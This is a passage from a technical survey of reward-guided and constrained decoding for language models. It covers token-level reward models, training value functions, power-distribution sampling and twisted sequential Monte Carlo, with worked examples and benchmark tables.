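Normalization makes these token scores less arbitrary. If they only had to add up to the right total, training could shift credit from a late token to an early one without changing the loss. Requiring π_r's next-token probabilities to sum to one rules this out. Xu and colleagues prove that any reward can take this form once a prompt-specific constant is subtracted. Subtracting this constant does not change the posterior.

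Their theorem shows that π_r can define any posterior that an ordinary reward model can. It does not show that the per-token rule samples from that posterior. Applying the earlier error identity to GenARM gives

L_t = Σ π_ref(v | prefix) × π_r(v | prefix)^(1/β)

and this sum generally varies from one prefix to another.

The direction of the error depends on what π_r learns. When its scale settings are 1, an ideal π_r gives each finished text a probability proportional to exp(r). A token's score therefore weights all possible completions equally when it sums exp(r), even those the base model would almost never write. In the example, the endings after A total 2e = 5.4 and those after B total e⁵ + 1 = 149.4, so GenARM would favor B by 27 to 1. Real preference data contain few implausible texts, so in practice the scores of such texts depend on how the network generalizes.

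In Xu and colleagues' tests on 300 dialogue prompts, GPT-4 preferred GenARM's response 65% of the time and ARGS's 26%. GenARM and DPO were nearly even, at 48% and 45%. GenARM took 7.3 seconds to write 128 tokens, while Transfer-Q, which extends each of ten candidate tokens by 20 tokens before scoring it, took 130.5 seconds. *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) use the same form of reward to balance several preferences, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

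*SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) trains token scores to reflect how well a response follows a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chat model. The loss uses the average score over a response and does not normalize the scores at each step, so it does not determine how credit is divided among the tokens. SyRuP adds a measure of how much the system prompt changes the base model's own preferences, then takes the top-scoring token instead of sampling from a posterior. With Llama 3.2 3B, an AI judge gave it an average of 4.23 out of 5, compared with 4.08 for GenARM, 3.86 for ARGS and 3.81 for the unsteered model. Token scores can evidently improve outputs without being accurate estimates of V*.

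A decoder can also score a prefix by its best continuation. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, train a reward model to give the best expansion of a prefix the highest score. The model scores all candidate tokens in a single call. This score matches the soft value only when β is near zero, so it is better suited to searching for one excellent text than to sampling at a moderate β.

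### How a network learns V*

FUDGE, twist functions and soft Q-functions are all ways to estimate V*. An optimal twist function equals V* up to a constant, and the soft Q-value of a token is β ln V* for the prefix with that token added. The methods differ mainly in how they train the network V̂.

The simplest method uses rollouts, which are texts that the base model completes from a prefix. The program computes φ for each finished text and trains V̂ to predict it from every prefix of that text. Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average, so an ideal network learns V*. For a constraint, this becomes a classification problem. FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier to predict whether the finished text will have a desired attribute. One version of Controlled Decoding uses FUDGE's procedure but predicts r instead of φ, so it learns the average reward.

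Like SHIM, this method gets few useful examples when successes are rare. Rollouts from the base model also seldom pass through the prefixes that a steered decoder will reach. Q♯ addresses this by having the steered decoder write up to a random point and the base model finish the text. The labels are still correct for V*, because the base model writes the completion. The network learns the whole distribution of rewards and computes the average of exp(r/β) from it, so the same network works for any β.

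Soft Q-learning relies on the recursion that V* satisfies. It penalizes the squared difference between

ln V̂(prefix) and ln Σ π_ref(v | prefix) × V̂(prefix + v)

and uses φ to fix the values of finished texts. The training texts can come from any source, because the sum already includes the base model's probabilities. However, the network learns partly from its own estimates, so errors near the end of a text can spread back to earlier prefixes. Zhou and colleagues avoid this kind of training because it is often unstable with deep networks.

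Noise-contrastive estimation trains a classifier to distinguish prefixes of texts drawn from the posterior from prefixes written by the base model. With equal numbers of each, the ideal classifier's log odds are

ln(π*(prefix) / π_ref(prefix)) = ln V*(prefix) − ln Z

Exponentiating the log odds gives V* up to a constant, which is enough for decoding. SIXO, an earlier method, learns twist functions this way.

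Zhao and colleagues proposed contrastive twist learning. At each length, V̂ implies a distribution over prefixes proportional to π_ref × V̂. Training minimizes the KL divergence from the posterior's distribution over prefixes to this implied distribution. Each update raises ln V̂ on prefixes of posterior samples and lowers it on prefixes drawn from the implied distribution. They chose this forward divergence in the hope that a decoder would be less likely to discard the prefixes of good texts early.

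SIXO and contrastive twist learning both need samples from the posterior, which the decoder is supposed to produce. Rejection sampling can supply exact samples if they are not too rare. Otherwise, we can draw texts from the current decoder and weight them using their true potentials. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) uses approximate posterior samples to retrain the base model as well. It then updates V̂ for the new model and repeats the process, which gradually moves the base model toward the target.

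V* depends on the base model, so changing that model changes the correct score. Rashid and colleagues consider this a drawback of Controlled Decoding, because its value function needs new rollouts for every base model. Mudgal and colleagues report that their scorer also worked on a base model it had not been trained for. A scorer reused this way can still guide the text toward higher rewards, but it does not exactly estimate the new model's average reward.

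Running V̂ also takes computation. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that sampling with a learned twist can require two forward passes per token, one for the base model and one for V̂. V̂ needs less computation if it is a small network that takes the base model's internal state as input. In *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026), such a network took less than 5% of the base model's running time, although the models in that paper refine a whole sequence in repeated steps instead of writing from left to right.

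### How close the learned scores come to the posterior

Zhao and colleagues used bounds on ln Z to estimate the divergence from the posterior in both directions. Each decoder generated one text at a time by per-token reweighting, with no later correction. They also trained language models with PPO, which minimizes KL(q‖π*), and with distributional policy gradient (DPG), which minimizes KL(π*‖q).

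In one task, a 33-million-parameter story model had to produce a rare kind of output identified by a classifier. In another, GPT-2 Medium had to write one-star product reviews. In the infilling task, the story model had to write 15 tokens leading into a given 10-token continuation, and the results are averages over 2,000 continuations. Each cell gives KL(q‖π*), then KL(π*‖q), in nats.

| Method | Rare outputs | One-star reviews | Infilling |
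|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
| Soft Q-learning | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.35 / 14.96 |
| SIXO | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.34 / 7.43 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.93 / 19.85 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |

The four twist-learning methods have the same target, V*, so their results differ because of how they are trained. FUDGE, which learns from rollouts, did poorly on rare outputs and on infilling. Contrastive twist learning gave the lowest divergences of the four except on infilling, where SIXO did better. Exact posterior samples were available for training on that task. SIXO could compare them with exact samples from the base model, while contrastive twist learning had to approximate its negative samples.

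On rare outputs, PPO had the lowest KL(q‖π*) and contrastive twist learning had the lowest KL(π*‖q). Each method minimizes the divergence on which it scored lowest. On infilling, PPO's KL(π*‖q) was nearly three times DPG's, which suggests that PPO missed many texts to which the posterior gives substantial probability. Zhao and colleagues recommend DPG when exact posterior samples are available for training and contrastive twist learning when they are not.

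The infilling errors are large even though the texts are short. A KL(q‖π*) of 23.93 nats means that the decoder gives the texts it writes, in the geometric mean, about 25 billion times their posterior probability. The models were small, and a larger network might estimate V* better. Infilling is also unusually hard, because one network had to learn a different V* for every continuation.

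## Does low-temperature sampling make the same error?

Low-temperature sampling raises each next-token probability to a power α greater than 1 and renormalizes, which makes likely tokens more likely. The temperature setting in most language model software is 1/α, not the β that scales a reward. Low-temperature sampling is per-token reweighting with the model's own probability as the score. It makes the same error as reweighting with other myopic scores, and here the missing factor has a simple form.

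### The power distribution

Suppose the reward of a finished text is its log probability under the base model, r(x) = ln π_ref(x). Then exp(r/β) is π_ref(x)^(1/β), and the posterior is

π*(x) = π_ref(x)^α / Z, with α = 1 + 1/β

This is the power distribution. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) derives it this way, as the optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning. Most experiments use α = 4, which corresponds to β = 1/3. A program can compute this reward exactly for any text, so any gap between low-temperature sampling and the power distribution comes from the sampling rule, not from errors in a reward model.

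Low-temperature sampling in effect scores a prefix by its own probability so far, raised to the power α − 1. The look-ahead value V* averages the same power over finished texts. Since the probability of a finished text is the probability of the prefix times that of the continuation,

V*(prefix + v) = π_ref(prefix + v)^(α−1) × ζ(v)

ζ(v) = Σ π_ref(continuation | prefix + v)^α

where the sum runs over every way the text could continue after v. The exact next-token rule, which Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, prove as a theorem, is therefore

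π*(v | prefix) ∝ π_ref(v | prefix)^α × ζ(v)

Low-temperature sampling omits ζ, which measures how concentrated the continuations are. ζ is 1 if v has only one possible continuation and 1/k^(α−1) if it has k equally likely ones. At α = 2, ζ is the probability that two independently sampled continuations are identical. Tomihari and Sato write ζ as exp(−(α − 1)H), where H is the Rényi entropy of the continuations, a measure of spread that equals ln k for k equally likely outcomes.

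Suppose token a has probability 0.6, spread evenly over six continuations, and token b has probability 0.4 and a single continuation. At α = 2, low-temperature sampling gives them weights of 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.4² = 0.16. The power distribution squares the probability of each whole text instead. The six texts that begin with a have probability 0.1 each, so their weights add up to 6 × 0.01 = 0.06, while the one text that begins with b still has 0.16.

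| First token | Base probability | Low temperature | ζ | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | 0.69 | 1/6 | 0.27 |
| b | 0.40 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.73 |

Low-temperature sampling raises a's probability above 0.60, while the power distribution, which is the target, lowers it to 0.27. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.42. At α = 4 the distance is 0.81, because a's probability is 0.84 under low-temperature sampling and 0.02 under the power distribution.

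Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in another paper titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, show that the distance can come arbitrarily close to 1 even for texts of two tokens. For example, if a had probability 0.99 spread over a million continuations, low-temperature sampling at α = 2 would almost always choose a, while a would have a probability of about 1% under the power distribution. The two distributions agree only if the product of the local normalizers is the same for every text, which is not true of ordinary language. This condition follows from the earlier error identity, and *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves it for low-temperature sampling.

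### Sampling by repeated revision

Interest in the power distribution grew after Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, used it to improve the reasoning of base models without any training. They sample from it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which repeatedly revises a text. At each step, the program picks a random position, keeps everything before it, and has the model rewrite the rest at low temperature. It accepts the new text with probability min(1, R), where

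R = [π_ref(new)^α × q(old)] / [π_ref(old)^α × q(new)]

and q is the probability of proposing each version from the shared prefix. Otherwise it keeps the old text. Z cancels from the ratio, so the program never has to sum over all texts.

With low-temperature proposals, the powers of π_ref also cancel in the acceptance ratio, leaving only the local normalizers at the rewritten positions. In the example, the normalizer at the second token is 1/6 after a and 1 after b, so the program always accepts a move from a to b but accepts a move from b to a only one time in six. Low-temperature sampling proposes a over b at odds of 2.25 to 1. The acceptance rule reduces these odds to 0.375 to 1, which match the power distribution's probabilities of 0.27 for a and 0.73 for b.

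For long texts, Karan and Du add 192 tokens at a time, up to 3,072, and attempt ten revisions after each addition. A revision can start anywhere in the text so far. The method becomes exact only as the number of revisions approaches infinity.

They compared it with training on competition mathematics problems using GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier. The tests were MATH500 (500 competition problems), HumanEval (164 Python programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). The table gives accuracy on a single attempt.

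| Model and test | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
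| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

Power sampling came within four points of GRPO on mathematics with the Qwen models and beat it on programming, which the GRPO training had not covered. The comparison with Phi-3.5-mini is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because GRPO barely improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse. Low temperature alone produced 63% to 77% of the improvement on MATH500, depending on the model. Looking ahead might account for the remaining three to eight points.

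When Qwen2.5-Math had several attempts at each MATH500 problem, it solved more problems with power sampling than with GRPO, whose results leveled off early. This diversity required much more computation. Karan and Du estimate that their method generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500, and its revisions have to run one after another.

### Faster approximations

Ji and colleagues avoid the revisions by estimating ζ directly. ζ is the average of π_ref(continuation)^(α−1) over continuations sampled from the base model, so the program can estimate it by sampling eight continuations for each of eight leading candidates and averaging this quantity. Dividing one noisy average by a sum of others introduces a bias, which they reduce with a jackknife. This method recomputes the estimate with each continuation left out in turn and uses the changes to cancel the largest part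 of the bias. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, this took 0.22 minutes per problem, compared with 2.5 minutes for Metropolis–Hastings.

In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) generate 64 texts in parallel at low temperature and correct them by sequential Monte Carlo, multiplying each text's weight by the local normalizer at every step. They prove that, among rules that don't look ahead, sampling at temperature 1/α gives these weights the least variance at each step. Low temperature is therefore the best such proposal for the power distribution, although sampling this way without the correction gives the wrong distribution. They also compare running time with ordinary sampling for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500.

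| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 64.0% | 1.00 |
| Low temperature | 62.8% | 72.0% | 1.24 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 70.6% | 76.2% | 28.30 |
| Estimated ζ | 70.8% | 75.6% | 2.5–3.5 |
| Power-SMC | 71.5% | 78.1% | 1.61 |

Karan and Du report a HumanEval score of 32.9% for the unsteered model, while Azizi and colleagues report 64.0%. With the higher baseline, the gain from Metropolis–Hastings on this test falls from 29 points to 12. Azizi and colleagues still list GRPO at 56.1%, the same figure as in the earlier paper, which would put the trained model below the untrained one. The claim that power sampling beats reinforcement learning at programming may therefore depend partly on how each group prompted the models or scored the programs.

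Other researchers kept Metropolis–Hastings and changed where it revises. If a 1,000-token proof commits to a strategy at token 20, a revision that starts at a uniformly random position reaches back that far only 2% of the time. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu start revisions where the model's uncertainty about the next token jumps. In a simplified model of reasoning, they prove that the number of revisions needed grows with the number of decisions in the text, whereas with uniform positions it can grow with the number of tokens. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, also concentrate revisions at uncertain points. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) instead adds a second chain with a smaller α, which moves more freely, and periodically proposes swapping the two chains' texts.

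Tomihari and Sato moved power sampling's extra computation into training by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own power-sampled solutions to 500 problems. The tuned model scored 72.2% on MATH500 with ordinary low-temperature decoding. The original model scored 68.3% at low temperature and 71.4% with power sampling, so accounting for future tokens added only about three points in their rerun.

### Do these methods reach the power distribution?

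In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) reproduced much of power sampling's accuracy gain on MATH500 but rejected the usual explanation for it. With Qwen2.5-7B, low temperature scored 63.1% and Power-SMC 70.6%. A simpler procedure scored 70.0% without targeting the power distribution. It generates 16 texts at once and, every 64 tokens, keeps only copies of the four most probable. On GPQA, Power-SMC scored only half a point higher than low temperature.

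Their diagnostics suggest that all three kinds of sampler mostly search for probable texts. In Power-SMC, the weight of 64 texts was concentrated on the equivalent of about eight within 64 tokens, and the final texts descended from six distinct prefixes. Metropolis–Hastings chains stalled at high-probability texts as α rose. Estimates of ζ have a similar problem, because the largest term makes up nearly all of the average when two continuations whose log probabilities differ by 10 nats contribute terms that differ by a factor of e³⁰ at α = 4.

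To get closer to the target, Talwar and colleagues trained the models to minimize KL(π‖π*), starting from low-temperature sampling so that training only had to learn the effect of ζ. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B improved from 75.4% to 78.4% on MATH500 and from 35.1% to 41.0% on GPQA, the best results of any method they tried on that model. Phi-3.5-mini scored 43.6% on MATH500, below the 46.6% it reached with Power-SMC. The base Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short answers.

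The power distribution itself can produce that collapse, since each added token can only lower a text's probability. Suppose a model spreads nearly all its probability evenly over e⁵⁰ full solutions and stops immediately one time in a million. At α = 4, the solutions have a total weight of e⁵⁰ × e⁻²⁰⁰ = e⁻¹⁵⁰, while the empty answer has a weight of about e⁻⁵⁵. The power distribution is a bad target here because it would almost always return the empty answer. Low-temperature sampling would almost never return it, because it ignores what could follow each token, and stopping is a very unlikely first token.

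The training experiment provides only limited evidence about exact sampling. Its loss equals KL(π‖π*) − ln Z, and Z is unknown, so a falling loss shows that π is getting closer to π* but not how far away it remains. Minimizing KL in this direction can also make π collapse onto a small part of a broader target, as Dymetman's example showed earlier.

### Likely texts and correct texts

The power distribution is worth reaching only if more probable answers tend to be correct. Tomihari and Sato prove that, for a given prompt, the rate at which average correctness changes with α equals the covariance between correctness and log probability under the power distribution. Increasing α therefore lowers average correctness when more probable answers tend to be wrong. As a control, they applied power sampling to a model with random weights, which raised the log probability but left accuracy at zero.

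Ji and colleagues give an example that favors the power distribution. A model asked for 2 + 2 starts by guessing with probability 0.6 and by planning with probability 0.4. Guessing leads to the right answer 55% of the time and planning 95% of the time, so the base model is right 71% of the time. At α = 4, low temperature raises this to 74% and the power distribution raises it to 86%. The power distribution does better because planning has more concentrated continuations than guessing.

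The opposite happens if the six continuations of a in the earlier example are different routes to the right answer and b's single continuation is wrong. The base model is right 60% of the time, low temperature at α = 2 raises this to 69%, and the power distribution lowers it to 27%. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* that this kind of competition between answers matters when a program samples several answers and takes the most common one. Replacing ordinary samples with power sampling at α = 4 made this method less accurate in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points. In a representative case, the correct answers gained probability overall, but the strongest wrong answer gained more.

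In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) made a broader comparison of eight decoding methods on six benchmarks. No method reliably beat low-temperature sampling across the benchmarks, even when they chose each method's best setting afterward. Across different questions, a model's more probable answers were usually more often correct, but a sampler has to choose between answers to the same question. Among those answers, the correlation between probability and correctness averaged about zero on every benchmark except MATH500, where it was positive. MATH500 is also where power sampling's advantage over low temperature has been most consistent. Tomihari and Sato acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out that the models' training data included benchmark problems, and a memorized solution would be both probable and correct.

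## How does twisted sequential Monte Carlo correct the error?

A decoder can measure the error from per-token reweighting as it generates text. The ratio π*(x)/q(x) is proportional to L₁ × … × L_T, and the decoder already computes the sum needed for each L_t when it normalizes. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) generates several texts at once and uses the L_t values to decide which texts to copy, which to drop and which to return at the end. It can use the same imperfect score V̂ that caused the per-token rule's error, although a worse score requires more texts.

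### Correcting finished texts

Importance sampling, the simplest correction, waits until the texts are complete. A program draws N texts from a proposal q, which can be any sampler that is able to write every text the posterior allows. It gives each text the weight

w(x) = π_ref(x) × φ(x) / q(x)

and returns one of the N texts, chosen with probability proportional to its weight. The program doesn't need to know Z, which would divide every weight by the same number.

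If the proposal is a token mask, a text's weight is L₁ × … × L_T. In the earlier example, 10% of the base model's continuations are valid after A and 90% after B. Masking produces A and B equally often, and gives texts that begin with A a weight of 0.1 and texts that begin with B a weight of 0.9. With two drafts, both begin with A a quarter of the time, so the program can only return A. Half the time, one draft begins with A and the other with B, and the program returns A with probability 0.1. The overall probability of A is therefore 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30.

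| Number of masked drafts | Probability of returning A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.17 |
| 16 | 0.11 |
| Posterior | 0.10 |

*Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) gives two guarantees for this procedure. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of Z, and the distribution of the returned text converges to the posterior as N grows. In the example, the expected average weight is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, which equals Z even with a single draft. The returned text is still biased at any finite N, because the selection step divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, and averaging a ratio generally gives a different result from dividing the averages. In this example, the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N.

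The effective sample size measures how evenly the weight is spread:

ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size equals N when all weights are equal and 1 when a single text has all the weight. Two drafts of each kind give 2² / 1.64 ≈ 2.4, so four masked drafts are equivalent to about 2.4 equally weighted ones.

Importance sampling becomes inefficient when a text contains many such choices, because the weights multiply. With ten independent copies of the A/B choice, 1,000 masked drafts have an effective sample size of only about seven. *A forward-only scheme for online learning of proposal distributions in particle filters* (2026) describes the same problem in statistics, where a few samples carry most of the weight.

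### Resampling while the texts grow

SMC applies the correction before the texts are finished. It starts with N empty texts, called particles, and repeats these steps:

1. **Extend.** Each unfinished particle draws its next token from the proposal.
2. **Weight.** The program multiplies each particle's weight by an incremental weight for the new token.
3. **Resample.** If the effective sample size has fallen below a threshold, the program draws N particles from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. It then gives all of them the average weight.

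When every particle has ended, the program returns one in proportion to its weight. The threshold is often N/2, though Xefteri and colleagues use N/4. The incremental weight is

w_t = [π_ref(x_t | prefix) / q(x_t | prefix)] × [V̂(prefix + x_t) / V̂(prefix)]

with φ in place of V̂ once the text is complete. The first ratio corrects for drawing from the proposal instead of the base model. The second records how the new token changes the estimated prospects of the text. Over a whole text, every intermediate V̂ cancels, so without resampling a particle ends with its importance weight, up to a constant.

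SMC also gives an unbiased estimate of Z. If the program resamples at every step and V̂(empty) = 1, the estimate is the product, over all steps including the last, of the average incremental weight:

Ẑ = (average of w₁) × (average of w₂) × … × (average of w_T)

If the sampler resamples less often, it instead averages the weights accumulated since the previous resampling. Zhao and colleagues prove that Ẑ is unbiased for any number of particles and any intermediate scores.

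Resampling greatly reduces the variance of Ẑ in the example with ten copies of the A/B choice. Suppose the program masks tokens and resamples after each pair, once it is clear from the mask whether A or B was the better choice. The variance relative to Z² is then about 6.4/N, compared with about 140/N for importance sampling. With a hundred copies, the figures are about 64/N and 3 × 10²¹/N for large N. Importance sampling needs one draft that gets nearly all the choices right, while SMC can copy the particles that got the latest choice right and continue from there.

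### Why resampling needs look-ahead

In that example, each mistake shows up one token later. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) describes the mask's weight L_t as a form of "hindsight", because it penalizes a prefix for how hard it was to continue without breaking the rule.

A reward for the finished text gives no such early signal. If the proposal is the base model and V̂ is 1 until the last token, every incremental weight before that token is also 1. Resampling then can't favor promising particles, so SMC is no better than drawing N complete drafts and choosing one by its potential.

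A twist function, which is V̂ in its role within SMC, moves this information earlier. It defines a target for every prefix length:

π_t(prefix) = π_ref(prefix) × V̂(prefix) / Z_t

where Z_t normalizes over prefixes of length t. At the last step φ replaces V̂, so the final target is the posterior whatever the twist was. With V̂ = V*, each intermediate target is the posterior's own distribution over prefixes, which contrastive twist learning tries to match.

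In the earlier reward example, both endings after A earn 1, while B leads to a reward of 5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. At β = 1, V* is 2.7 after A and 15.7 after B. If five of ten particles start with each token and the base model then finishes all ten, the chance that at least one earns 5 is 41%. Resampling the particles in proportion to V* before finishing them would leave eight or nine on B and raise that chance to 59%. Most particles on B would still earn 0, because the base model still samples the ending.

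Within limits, the twist can be chosen freely. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) suggests rewarding partial sentences that already contain the characteristic words of the required construction, which reduces the variance of the weights without changing the target. But V̂ must not be zero for a prefix that could still lead to a valid text, because the program would drop that prefix and no later weight could restore it. Giving a positive value to a prefix that cannot lead to a valid text only wastes computation.

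### Using the twist to choose tokens

The twist can also guide the choice of each token. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for a given V̂, the proposal that minimizes the variance of the next incremental weight is

q(v | prefix) ∝ π_ref(v | prefix) × V̂(prefix + v)

They call this the twist-induced proposal, and it is exactly the per-token rule. Substituting it into the formula for w_t cancels the new token and leaves

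w_t = Σ π_ref(v | prefix) × V̂(prefix + v) / V̂(prefix) = L_t

SMC with this proposal therefore runs per-token reweighting on N texts, called particles, with weights given by the error identity. If V̂ = V*, every L_t equals 1, so all particles keep equal weights and a single particle is an exact sample from the posterior.

In the A/B example, suppose a learned twist estimates the values as 0.3 after A and 0.7 after B, instead of 0.1 and 0.9. The program then writes A 30% of the time, and the remaining correction comes from the weights, which are 0.33 for A and 1.29 for B if V̂(empty) is 0.5. The table gives the probability of returning A when the program draws N texts this way and picks one with probability proportional to its weight.

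| Score for the first token | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Approximate twist | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| V* | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

All three rows approach 0.10 as N grows, so a poor twist increases the number of particles needed but doesn't change the target. If the twist badly undervalues a good prefix, the error can still be large when N is small. With estimates of 0.99 for A and 0.01 for B, ten particles would all begin with A in 90% of runs, and the program would return A in each of those runs.

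Unlike the per-token rule, SMC also needs V̂ to have a consistent scale across prefixes. A factor that depends only on the prefix cancels when the rule chooses a token, but it changes the relative weights of different particles. Zhao and colleagues point out that a network trained only to give the right next-token probabilities may therefore be a good proposal but a misleading guide for resampling. Normalizing its scores at every step avoids the arbitrary factors but also makes every intermediate weight equal to 1, so resampling no longer favors promising prefixes.

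In practice, the proposal can fall short of the ideal for two reasons. First, running a separate reward model on every possible last token may take too much computation, so Zhao and colleagues choose that token with a learned approximation and then multiply the weight by φ/V̂ for the text actually written. Second, the proposal is optimal only if the program resamples after every token. If it resamples every ten tokens, the best proposal would choose all ten together, which usually requires an impractically large sum.

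### From particle filters to language models

SMC comes from statistics, where researchers use it to track something hidden, such as a moving object's position, from a series of noisy measurements. Gordon and colleagues introduced the basic version, the bootstrap particle filter, in 1993. This filter moves each particle at random and then weights it by how well it fits the new measurement. Pitt and Shephard's auxiliary particle filter of 1999 uses the next measurement to choose which particles to move before moving them. The twist-induced proposal allows the same order, because L_t does not depend on the new token. The program can copy the promising prefixes first, and each copy then draws its own next token.

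Twisted particle filters, which Whiteley and Lee named in a 2014 paper, extend the preview to all future measurements. Language models need this extension when the only measurement is a score for the finished text.

Lew and colleagues applied SMC to large language models in 2023 and released LLaMPPL, a programming library in which users specify how to extend a text and how to weight each step. Under the five-letter rule, where masking got stuck at "mortg", SMC continued "The Fed says" with "it will buy $100B in debt per month". LLaMPPL stores the model's internal state for every prefix it has processed, so it doesn't have to recompute that state for copied particles, and SMC takes about as much computation as beam search.

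Beam search also keeps several texts, but it looks for the most probable one. With a large beam, it completed "The Fed says" with just "no". The model assigns that answer a probability of about 8 in a million, which is still more than it assigns any single longer sentence. A sampler would almost never return "no", because the longer sentences have far more probability in total.

In another test, Lew and colleagues looked for a sentence that was probable under both of two prompts. They compared drawing tokens using one prompt and weighting them by the other with drawing tokens using both. The two methods have the same posterior, but drawing from both prompts gave a higher average ln Ẑ over ten runs, which indicates more accurate sampling. These were small demonstrations in a workshop paper, and the scores used at most a few steps of lookahead. Zhao and colleagues added twists learned from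 the final potential.

### Correct weights without checking every token

Masking also provides L_t, but only if the program checks every token in the vocabulary. This is slow when the check means running a simulator or an arbitrary program on each of 100,000 candidates. Lipkin and colleagues use adaptive weighted rejection sampling to avoid checking every token.

The program draws a token from the base model and checks it. If the token breaks the rule, the program removes it, renormalizes the rest and draws again. The first permitted token has exactly the distribution that masking would give it. The program then continues in the same way, without restoring the rejected tokens, until it draws a permitted token again, which may be the same one. It estimates L_t as

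(1 − ψ) / (n + 1)

where ψ is the total base probability of the tokens rejected before the first permitted one, and n is the number rejected in both rounds.

Suppose only two tokens can follow, a permitted one with probability 0.1 and a forbidden one with probability 0.9, so L_t is 0.1. The program draws the forbidden token first 90% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0.1/2 = 0.05. It draws the permitted token and then the forbidden one 9% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0.5. It draws the permitted token twice 1% of the time, which gives an estimate of 1. The average is 0.045 + 0.045 + 0.01 = 0.10, which equals L_t. SMC remains valid if independent, unbiased estimates replace the exact L_t, although their noise makes the weights more variable.

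The method usually checks only two or three tokens per step, and fewer when the base model already follows the rule. On a pattern-matching task, decoding with the fast sampler took 0.13 seconds per text, while checking the full vocabulary took 6.91 seconds, about 50 times as long. This comparison used a single text and no second round. SMC with five particles took 0.36 seconds.

Lipkin and colleagues compared their sampler with other methods on five tasks, using 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Each figure is the percentage of correct outputs, except on the molecule task, where it is the average drug-likeness score out of 100.

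| Task | One locally constrained text | Ten unconstrained drafts, invalid ones discarded | SMC, 10 particles, base-model proposal | SMC, 5 particles, constrained proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL queries | 56.9 | 60.0 | 59.6 | 60.8 |
| JSON documents | 78.1 | 84.5 | 86.6 | 90.3 |
| Formal goals for a planner | 18.0 | 20.5 | 47.9 | 52.8 |
| Molecules | 56.8 | 53.9 | 54.9 | 56.8 |
| Text patterns | 99.3 | 78.1 | 79.6 | 99.0 |

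SMC with the constrained proposal greatly improved results on planning goals and clearly improved them on JSON. On SQL, its advantage over ten unconstrained drafts was within the margin of error, and it took 5.3 seconds per question while the drafts took 2.8. It did not improve results on molecules or text patterns, where the check rejects a prefix as soon as no valid completion remains. On the other three tasks, the check can accept a prefix that has no valid completion. Some of SMC's gain there probably comes from discarding failed texts rather than restoring the right proportions among valid ones. The experiments cannot separate these two effects because they measured task performance, not distance from the posterior.

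### Bounding the distance from the posterior

To measure that distance directly, we need ln Z. The KL divergence of any sampler q from the posterior is

KL(q‖π*) = (average of ln[q(x) / (π_ref(x) φ(x))] over texts from q) + ln Z

The program can estimate the average from samples if it can compute q's probabilities. Zhao and colleagues use SMC to bound ln Z from both sides.

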